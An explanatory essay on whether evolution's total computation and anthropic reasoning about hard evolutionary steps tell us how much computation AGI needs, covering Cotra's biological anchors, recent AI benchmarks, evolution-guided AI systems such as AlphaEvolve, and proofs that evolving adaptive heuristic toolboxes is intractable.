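Many people distrust SIA because it can outweigh almost any evidence. With Shulman and Bostrom's hypotheses, it favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000. If biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against it would still be 10^976 to one. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes".

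These seem good reasons not to rely on SIA alone to answer a question about biology, but SSA has the problem that its answers depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If your reference class is everyone God created, SSA gives heads a probability of 100/101. If it is only the people who know they are in the first ten rooms, SSA gives 1/2. SIA avoids this problem because it gives 1/2 with either class.

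SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, either. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved early, few civilisations would be as late as ours, and earlier ones might have colonised Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as Hard Intelligence requires.

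### Clever animals outside our line

Someone who relies on SSA needs evidence that our existence doesn't guarantee. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, can provide it. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools. Our line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in intelligence. The apes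 add less evidence that intelligence evolved independently, because chimpanzees and humans inherited most of theirs from the same recent ancestors.

Getting from the worm to a crow therefore seems unlikely to have taken extraordinary luck on a planet like Earth. Shulman sees three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such a worm. There may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and the selection effect hides how lucky that was.

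A trait can evolve many times and still depend on a lucky step in a shared ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, so brains could depend just as much on some obscure feature of early neurons that was very improbable.

The absence of other species with human-level intelligence may not be evidence of a hard step just before humans, because the first species to build a civilisation may prevent others from doing so. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-level intelligence could have evolved several times among our close relatives, with our own species driving the rest to extinction. Whether humans did this to the Neanderthals is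 still disputed. The cleverness of crows may also be poor evidence about how hard human-level intelligence is to evolve, since their brains may work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as chess programs beat every human at chess without being good at much else.

### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

The time intelligence took to evolve provides more evidence. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter noted that human intelligence took about half the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime to appear, although brain evolution has little to do with how long stars burn. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically took about that long, the match would be a coincidence. Carter favoured the explanation that it typically takes far longer than a star lasts. In that case,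 most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it within their star's lifetime.

Carter's model consists of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time far exceeds the time a planet has available. Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T and intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence. Once the previous step has happened, step i happens at a constant rate λᵢ, so the probability density of a wait of length t is

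λᵢ × e^(−λᵢt).

Because the expected wait, 1/λᵢ, is much longer than T, the exponential stays close to 1 throughout the planet's habitable time. The density for any particular set of waits that fits into T is therefore approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ.

This doesn't depend on the waits, so on planets where all the steps succeed, every set of waits that fits within T is equally likely. The steps divide T into n + 1 intervals: the n waits and the time left over at the end. Swapping any two intervals gives an equally likely history, so all the intervals have the same average length. They add up to T, so each averages T/(n + 1).

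The difficulty of the steps affects only the chance of success, which is about λ₁ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ/n!. If a planet has five billion years to complete two steps, with expected waits of 100 billion and 10,000 billion years, its chance is about one in 80,000. On the planets that succeed, each wait averages about 1.7 billion years, with another 1.7 billion left over, so nobody there could tell from the dates that one step was a hundred times harder than the other.

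In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson uses the same result to argue that life could have appeared early on Earth even if its origin was very improbable. He compares the steps to five locks that a person must pick by trial and error within an hour. Three of the locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but in one successful attempt the three longest times were 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours.

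How much longer Earth will stay habitable also helps us estimate the number of hard steps. If Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion, the total window is 5.2 billion years and the estimate is about four steps. In 1983, Carter expected Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun kept burning steadily, which suggested only one or two steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he raised the number. A single remaining interval is a poor guide to the number of steps, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention an analysis in which even 12 fit within a 95% confidence interval.

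A very large number of hard steps doesn't fit, though. If n hard steps all finish within the habitable time, the chance that they finish in the first 80% of it is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps, but about two in ten billion for 100.

The model also limits how many hard steps could be recent. If there were five and the last produced humans, the chance that another fell within the past six million years is about 0.6%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has probably been at most one since our line split from that of chimpanzees, which is still compatible with something like Squark's hard module. But Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, find that if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps will cluster towards the present, which would make recent hard steps more likely than this model implies.

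### Rare, or waiting for oxygen?

Carter's model assumes that the steps were hard, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard they were from when they occurred. They considered up to four transitions: the origins of life, eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants), sex and human intelligence. They started by giving equal probability to every tenfold range of expected waiting times between about the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^10 billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where the transitions occurred.

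In a version with life, eukaryotes and intelligence, the results changed as follows:

| Chance that an Earth-like planet completes all the steps | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Below one in 10^12 | 49% | 94% |
| Below one in 10^24 | 16% | 70% |

The dates rule out fast steps. Eukaryotes appeared about two billion years after life did, and if the expected wait had been 100 million years, the chance of waiting that long would have been about two in a billion. But the dates fit an expected wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a trillion trillion, so the weight given to these extreme values depends on the starting probabilities. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate that the expected wait would have to be capped at about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability to planets having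 a better than 10% chance of success. They consider such a limit unrealistically strict, and I agree that nothing we know about the origin of life justifies it. Still, the result is better evidence that some steps were slow than that intelligence is as rare as one in 10^24.

We can test the model by looking at red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years. With two hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 200 times as long as Earth is 200², or 40,000, times as likely to produce intelligence. We don't orbit a red dwarf, so the model predicts that something makes their planets very bad places for complex life.

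Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They consider five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, roughly as Carter's model predicts. But people mostly consider these steps improbable because each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that.

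An evolutionary transition may seem to have happened only once because the evidence of other cases has been lost. Plants and algae descend from a cell that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of them. A transition may also happen only once because the first lineage to make it takes the available resources, or changes the planet so much that nothing else can repeat it. Life itself may be an example, since the oxygen it released destroyed the conditions in which it began.

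One test that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues propose is to look for a second, independent instance of a transition. Finding one would show that the transition isn't extremely rare, but failing to find one is little evidence that it is if the traces would have disappeared or the first instance would have prevented a second.

Mills and colleagues attribute the delay to changes in Earth's environment. People can't live permanently where there is less than about 53% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for roughly the past 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals need much less oxygen, but probably couldn't have evolved before about 2.2 billion years ago.

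Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which intelligence had to wait for oxygen and then for land vertebrates. It gave fast steps more weight, but over 60% of the probability still went to chances below one in 10^12. Oxygen doesn't settle the matter because our date can fit a hard step and an easy step almost equally well. Suppose the window for human-level intelligence opened 400 million years ago and closes in a billion years. If intelligence is a single hard step, its probability density at our date, given success, is 1/1.4, or 0.71 per billion years. If it is an easy step with an expected wait of 200 million years, the density is 5 × e^(−2), or 0.68 per billion years.

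The oxygen explanation removes most of Carter's reason for rejecting the view that intelligence evolves easily, but it does not show that the view is correct. Mills and colleagues say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model. They also allow that the rise of oxygen might have been improbable, in which case our existence depended on geological luck.

### Adding the luck to evolution's computation

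If evolution needed luck to produce minds, repeating its success may take far more computation than we estimate it performed on Earth. If the chance of success was one in a million, the simplest correction is to assume a million reruns, and so a million times the computation. The LessWrong post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises this problem, and its discussion arrives at a smaller correction.

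The calculation there uses a later model of Hanson's, in which expanding civilisations start about a billion light years apart. A region of that size contains around 10^20 planets, so each has roughly one chance in 10^20 of producing such a civilisation in ten billion years. With N hard steps, the chance of success grows as the Nth power of the time available. Raising it from 10^−20 to around even odds therefore requires running evolution for about 10^(20/N) times longer:

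| Hard steps | Extra computation | Cotra's 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 |
| 5 | 10^4 times | 10^45 |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 |

With Hanson's estimate of about ten steps, the correction is only a factor of 100. One long run does better than many short ones because it keeps the steps it has already completed, whereas each new planet starts from the beginning.

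However, the formula works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are two, one with an expected wait of ten times the planet's habitable time and the other 10^19 times. The chance of success is still of the order of 10^−20, but a single run would need about 10^19 times the habitable time, instead of 10^10 times. The dates of hard steps don't show how hard each one was, so they can't rule this out. The figure of 10^20 planets is also uncertain, and the post's author worried that in an infinite universe the chance of success could be arbitrarily small.

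The correction may also be unnecessary if the luck came early, because an engineer who starts with working computers doesn't have to repeat the origin of life. The post argues that the change from apes to humans happened too quickly to be a hard step, and that if it were one, there would have to be around 100 in total. That is probably right if the step first became possible in our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. But if it had been possible since, say, the first mammals, the wait was much longer.

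### The simplicity argument under each assumption

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the conclusion that minds are fairly easy to evolve holds up well, but it does not depend on the simplicity of natural selection. The same reasoning would lead to the same conclusion even if the rule of selection were very complicated.

Under SSA, the existence of human minds provides no support for premise 2, and the dates suggest that minds did not evolve very easily, unless something like oxygen levels explains the delay. Octopuses and crows support part of the premise, because they make it less likely that the steps from worm to crow took extreme luck. Whether the origin of neurons or the last stretch to human intelligence took such luck remains open, and Shulman says the answer depends on the odds a person starts with.

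The timing of any hard steps in evolution also matters to engineers. Shulman points out that they don't have to design multicellular life, and that they can dissect and study animal nervous systems even if those took great luck to evolve. If all the hard steps came before the first mammals, getting from a mouse's abilities to a human's may not take long, and AI might do it with little warning.

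## Evolution's computation compared with that of today's AI

Engineers have already built machines that can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, using far less computation than evolution used. The largest training run with a published estimate took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's figure for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is 200 trillion times as large. The significance of this gap depends on what we can infer about AI from evolution's total.

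### A ceiling, a floor or neither

Evolution's total computation doesn't set a floor, an amount that every method needs, because the amount one method uses doesn't limit how little another could use. For example, a person can find a name in a phone book by reading every page, but that doesn't show that every method of finding it requires reading every page.

Cotra used the total as a cautious ceiling, an amount that should be enough even if engineers find nothing much cleverer than evolution. It was one of several anchors in her 2020 forecast, and she gave it a weight of 10%. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises her estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020:

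| Anchor | Median estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain performs in a lifetime, with an allowance for less efficient machines | 10^27 | 5% |
| Training a neural network that runs at the speed of a brain (three versions) | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
| The same, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. Under the evolution anchor alone, the chance that somebody could afford the computation does not reach 50% until around 2090.

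The same post disputes that 10^41 is a safe ceiling. When a child learns, the thing that improves is the brain, and neural computations do the improving, so it makes sense to count them. In evolution, the thing that improves is the DNA. A worm's neurons affect later DNA only through its offspring, and so do the chemistry of its gut and the soil around it. There is no special reason to count the neurons and leave out the rest. The post therefore counts atoms, with the same inputs as the 10^60 FLOP estimate described earlier. (It prints the total as 10^70, but those inputs multiply to 10^60.)

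This seems right, but an engineer with 10^41 FLOP is sure to succeed only if shortcuts save at least as much computation as the count leaves out, including what it would take to simulate the world and make up for any luck that evolution had. Cotra thought they probably would, but that is a judgement about what engineers can do. On the other hand, a ceiling of 10^60 is of little practical use, and according to the post itself there is little reason to expect that AI will come anywhere near it.

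One defence of the anchor argues that a ceiling can be useful even if nobody will reach it. Suppose governments ban every training run more than ten times larger than today's largest, and then someone proves that a run 100 times larger would produce human-level AI. The proof would be a reason to expect AI sooner, even though the larger run is banned, because a few years of research could easily cut the compute the method needs by a factor of ten. A critic replied that programmers often find savings of a factor of ten, but a saving of 10^10 nearly always comes from a different kind of algorithm, and the amount of computation the old algorithm needed is no guide to how much the new one will need. The critic also asked what would change if brute-force evolution took 10^60 operations.

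Removing the evolution anchor from Cotra's forecast would lower the estimated chance of transformative AI this century by only about five percentage points, because the anchor has a weight of 10% and gives about even odds by 2100.

### Different ways of spending computation

Yudkowsky argued more broadly in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that evolution and AI researchers use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. He compared this to power consumption. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will match it once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use power so differently.

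An example from neural network training supports him. Suppose a network has a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, and an engineer wants to know which way to nudge each one. Nudging them one at a time and testing the network after each takes a billion tests. Backpropagation, the method used for gradient descent, works backwards from the network's error and finds all billion directions with about three times the computation of a single test. Natural selection has no equivalent. It can test many variants at once, but each life yields only an overall outcome, which doesn't show which gene was at fault.

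The anchors still have defenders, including a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), who considers them a bad way to predict when AI will arrive but better than the alternatives. The commenter suggests that two very different search processes may be comparable by a single quantity, roughly how much of the search space each has effectively covered, as long as both are far from perfect. If so, human designs should lag behind natural ones by about the same amount in many fields. The commenter admits that the evidence for this is thin, and wants to see whether the lag was the same in 1950 or 2000.

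Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a related problem, raised by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, with Cotra's estimate that the machine learning of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Cotra based the estimate partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Learning algorithms change much faster than that, so it's hard to see how the comparisons could show how efficient the algorithms were in 2020.

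In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to using evolution as a model of AI development. He distinguishes the outer algorithm, evolution, which searches through genomes, from the inner algorithm, which is the learning a brain does during its life. If AI development resembled evolution, engineers would write a search program and wait for it to discover a good learning algorithm. Byrnes expects them to write the learning algorithm themselves and leave only minor settings to automatic search.

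One of his reasons is the amount of computation required. Nobody can judge a learning algorithm without letting it learn, so if each candidate needs 10^24 FLOP, about what a human-sized brain performs in 32 years, testing a million candidates takes 10^30 FLOP. Another reason is that people are good at this kind of design. He has been largely right so far, since researchers worked out gradient descent and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, mostly by hand.

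In Byrnes's view, a training run is more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution. The match isn't exact, because a network starts from random numbers while a newborn's brain already has much of its structure. Training has to supply some of what the genome supplies in animals, which may be one reason the largest known run used about 500 times as much computation as a brain does in those 32 years.

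### What has been built

That run produced Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. Newer models have probably used more. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a model from September 2026 on this trend would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

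The comparison with evolution is also slightly unfair, because Cotra's total includes all the animals that left no descendants, while 5 × 10^26 covers only the final, successful run. Epoch AI reports that companies use many times as much computation on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release as on the final run. Even if we allow a thousand times as much, the total is 5 × 10^29 FLOP, and evolution's is still 200 billion times larger.

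Training runs would have to keep growing fivefold a year to reach 10^41 FLOP around 2046, and they almost certainly won't. A current AI chip performs roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would take 10^29 joules, about a billion years of the world's present electricity use.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well these systems cope with unfamiliar situations. It is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the moves do and what counts as winning. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The scoring penalises trial and error heavily, so a system that takes 100 actions where a good human player takes 10 gets 1% for that level. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, Anthropic's Claude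 Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets the model keep notes as it plays. With a different harness that also preserved its internal reasoning, it scored 99.9%.

Some of this progress may come from practice with similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the previous version. ARC Prize also cautions, in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that a perfect score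 would not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, more than double Astra's 29.8%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* says the improvement extends to tasks nobody had explicitly trained it on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, it found that they could not yet replace its staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

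These systems may not be fully robust adaptive minds, but they handle much that is new to them. Engineers starting from where humanity is now evidently need far less than 10^41 FLOP to build them.

### Why the forecast came out late

Cotra's forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2052. In a 2026 reassessment, Astral Codex Ten concludes that this was probably about 20 years too late, since most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The error came mainly from underestimating how fast the industry would approach the anchors, rather than from the anchors themselves.

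The forecast depended on effective computation, meaning the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected this to grow about 3.6-fold a year. John Crox's 2025 analysis, using Epoch AI's data, found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, effective computation would grow about 600-fold at the first rate and about 140,000-fold at the second.

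Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra relied largely on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of about 70% a year. She reduced this to about 30% a year, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. The actual rate was about 200% a year. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that researchers had already made the obvious improvements on AlexNet's easy task, while many improvements remained to be made on harder tasks. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

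That is still a forecast, and it provides very little evidence about evolution. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes the result.

Recent progress in AI does fit Yudkowsky's point about incomparable processes, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training, changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A count of FLOP doesn't include the thought people put into working out how to do those things.

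### What today's models inherit

A language model starts as random numbers, but its training consists largely of predicting text that people wrote, so we can't conclude that producing a mind from nothing takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The computation people did in writing a language model's training text can be roughly estimated. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion word fragments, or some 11 trillion words. If people wrote all of them at 20 words a minute, the writing took 3.3 × 10^13 seconds. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, the writers' brains performed about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in that time, over 60 times as much as Grok 4's training run. That counts only the time they spent writing. If the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived survived 30 years on average, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP in total. Neither figure includes the computation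 evolution did to produce those brains.

A model doesn't need all of that, since much human text is repetitive or wrong. But unlike evolution, a model trained on text can learn from finished solutions to a great many problems, from counting to quantum mechanics, and from explanations at every level in between. The problems in a library therefore range from easy to hard, like the tasks rewarded in the Avida experiments, though nobody arranged them that way for machines.

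Text also provides far more feedback than organisms' survival and reproduction do. If each of the 15 trillion text fragments used to train Llama 3 gave the network just one bit, the total would be 100,000 times the information that natural selection gathers in 500 million generations at Kimura's rate. A network can't retain all of it.

The inheritance matters even when the task is new. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated some of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games into algebraic notation, and ARC Prize found that Astra recorded the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. The models learned algebra and logic from their training text, and people had spent thousands of years developing both.

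The chips, the transformer and gradient descent also came from evolved minds, so engineers are like someone who adds a bacterium to Bennett's flask of broth. The small amount of computation used in training is evidence that minds take little computation to produce once other minds have left a detailed record. To learn how much they take without such a record, someone would have to produce a robust adaptive mind with no human text, and none of these results comes close to that.

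### Evolution with a trained model

Some engineers still use variation and selection, but in the most successful recent systems the variation is no longer blind. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues described in 2025, evolves computer programs. A language model reads some of the best programs found so far and proposes changes, an automatic test scores the results, and the good ones go back into the pool. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also improved scheduling in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

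AlphaEvolve can get useful results from thousands of proposals because they come from a language model trained on millions of working programs. Nearly all random changes to a program's text would stop it from running. A little knowledge of replicators was enough to shorten the search in the BFF experiments, and the language model supplies far more knowledge than that. Selection still helps, since the system performed worse when its designers switched off the evolutionary part and kept asking for changes to the original program.

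The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, applies the idea to a coding assistant that edits its own code. Each new version tries a set of real programming problems, and the system keeps an archive of old versions so that a weak one can still have successful descendants. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. A run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

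Throughout the run, though, only the code around the assistant's language model evolved, such as the tools for editing files. The model itself, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. Its training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The evolutionary run therefore cost about a thousandth as much as training the model, and it depended on the model to propose the changes.

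Evolution strategies do use random variation. The computer makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, tests them all, and shifts the original towards the copies that did best. Qiu, Gan, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to improve language models with up to eight billion parameters, and got better results on an arithmetic puzzle than with standard reinforcement learning. They needed only 30 copies per round, while earlier work on networks with millions of parameters had often used 10,000 or more.

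Thirty random nudges is surprisingly few. In a model with a billion parameters, the direction they pick out would have a correlation of only about 0.0002 with the direction of steepest improvement. The method probably works because a trained model already has most of the required abilities, and many small changes to its parameters therefore make it noticeably better or worse at the puzzle.

Other researchers have used evolution strategies to train small language models from random weights, which is closer to what nature did. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that this training was stable, but it used very large populations, and the models still learned from human text.

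## Proofs that human-like minds are intractable to evolve or to learn

Researchers working with the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij have published proofs that formal versions of two tasks, evolving human-like minds and learning human-like behaviour, are intractable, meaning that no algorithm can do them in polynomial time. These proofs go further than the 2015 analogy between AGI and NP-complete problems because they define the tasks exactly. Yet brains did evolve, and language models learn a good deal of human behaviour from text. How far the proofs apply to real minds depends on how well the definitions fit them.

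### Timetables and maps

Suppose an office has to fit four meetings, A, B, C and D, into three time slots. Two meetings clash if somebody has to attend both, and every pair clashes except A and D. To find a timetable, we can draw a map with one country for each meeting, give two countries a common border if their meetings clash, and colour the map with three colours so that neighbours always differ. We can colour A and D red, B blue and C yellow, so A and D can share the first slot, with B in the second and C in the third. If A and D clashed too, all four countries would border one another, and three colours wouldn't be enough.

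This kind of translation is called a reduction. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, use the same pair of problems to explain the method. Translating is quick in both directions, so anyone who could quickly colour every map could quickly solve every timetable. (The clashes in a large timetable may not fit on a flat map, and the translation then needs extra countries where the lines cross.)

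Timetabling is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A reduction shows that colouring maps with three colours is also NP-hard. But nobody has proved that fast methods for these problems are impossible.

The translation has to start from the problem we already know is hard. If that problem is timetabling, and we want to show that colouring maps is also hard, we have to turn timetables into maps. Turning maps into timetables would show only that timetabling is at least as hard as colouring maps. The translation also has to produce genuine examples of the new problem. A child may quickly colour every map in a colouring book, even though colouring maps in general is NP-hard, because the maps that encode difficult timetables aren't in the book.

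A proof that minds are hard to produce therefore needs an exact definition of the task and a reduction from a known hard problem. It also needs a reason to think that the cases the reduction produces can occur in the real task. That reason can't come from mathematics alone, because it depends on facts about animals, people and their surroundings.

### Fitting a toolbox to an environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that people make many decisions with an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics. For example, someone guessing the winner of a tennis match can pick the more famous player. People and dogs catch flying objects by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating a trajectory. Each heuristic is easy to apply, but something has to match heuristics to situations. In the theory, evolution and learning do this.

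Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues asked how far evolution alone could match heuristics to environments in *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* (2015). Otworowska and others later proved that this matching problem is NP-hard, and Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues extended the proof in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019).

In their definition, an environment has a list of possible events and a list of situations. Each situation specifies which events occur and which of the available actions are satisfactory. A heuristic is an ordered list of cues with an action attached to each, such as "if she smiles, trust her". The animal takes the action attached to the first cue that applies, or a default action if none does. A toolbox is a set of heuristics plus a selector of the same form that chooses between them. According to *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (Sweers,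 2015), this form covers eight of the ten heuristics on Gigerenzer's list.

The score of a toolbox is

er = the number of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action / the total number of situations.

The problem is to find a toolbox, within a size limit, that scores at least a minimum, er_min, in a given environment. Rich and colleagues calculate that an environment with 100 events and 10 actions allows about 3 × 10^198 toolboxes. The number of possible toolboxes doesn't by itself make the problem hard, as the 100-bit example showed.

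The proof starts from an NP-hard problem called Dominating Set. An example is deciding whether at most k fire stations can be placed so that every town has a station or borders a town that has one. A simple version of the reduction turns each town into both an event and a situation. In a town's situation, the events for that town and its neighbours occur, and the right action is "go". In one extra situation, no events occur, and the right action is "stay".

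Suppose that a single heuristic with at most k cues gives the right choice in every situation. If none of the events it checks occurred in some town's situation, it would give the same choice there as in the empty situation, and one of the two would be wrong. So every town's situation includes at least one of those events, and stations in the matching towns would protect the whole region. Conversely, any set of at most k stations that protects the region gives us a perfect heuristic, which is to go if any of the matching events occurs and otherwise stay. A fast way to find toolboxes would therefore also be a fast way to place fire stations.

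### Attempts to make the problem easier

Rich and colleagues tried several assumptions that might have made adaptation tractable. One was that a good enough toolbox is guaranteed to exist. This guarantee doesn't help, because a computer can quickly check a toolbox against every situation. If a fast method found a good enough toolbox whenever one existed, we could run it on any environment and check the result. If the result failed the check, we would know that no good enough toolbox existed, so the method would also solve the original problem.

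According to the Radboud University press release *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), the original proof opened up research on how environments and brains evolve together. Rich and colleagues therefore also studied gradual change, in which a toolbox that already fits its environment must adapt to one new event, situation or action. This is NP-hard too, because fast adjustments would make the whole toolbox fast to build. An environment with 100 events, 1,000 situations and two actions takes only 1,102 additions to build from nothing. A small change in the environment can require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox, and an animal that improves by small steps may get stuck.

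The theorem shows that such changes exist, but not that they are common. It also doesn't cover environments that animals change to suit themselves, for example by digging burrows.

Limiting the number of actions to two doesn't make the problem tractable, and neither does limiting the toolbox to one heuristic. Rich and colleagues don't identify a realistic restriction that does.

Some restrictions would make the problem tractable. If the toolbox is a single heuristic with three cues chosen from 100 events and two possible actions, it has about 120 million possible versions, and a computer could test them all. With ten cues, it has about 10^26. For any fixed number of cues, the number of versions grows only as a power of the number of events.

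An environment that divides into separate problems would help much more. Suppose an animal faces 100 kinds of problem, can tell which kind it is facing, and needs a three-cue heuristic for each. Adapting each heuristic separately would mean testing about 12 billion versions in total, whereas testing every combination would take about 10^809 trials. Real environments may well be partly like this, since a rule for judging tennis players has little effect on how well a person catches a ball. Rich and colleagues (2020) similarly suggest that the world must be "friendly" to both cognition and evolution.

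### If evolution managed it anyway

One objection is that brains did evolve, so evolution must have solved the problem. Rich and colleagues reply that this assumes people have a full adaptive toolbox, and that a few impressive heuristics don't show that they do. Researchers choose both the heuristic and the environment in these examples, so the matches may not be representative.

Rich and colleagues accept that evolution could have been lucky but deny that luck explains anything. If a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, we should suspect that something about the coin made tails likely. They add that one lucky result wouldn't be enough, because the environment keeps changing and each change can pose another intractable problem. The theorem also holds for processes that make random choices, if another widely held conjecture is true, that such choices can't make intractable problems tractable.

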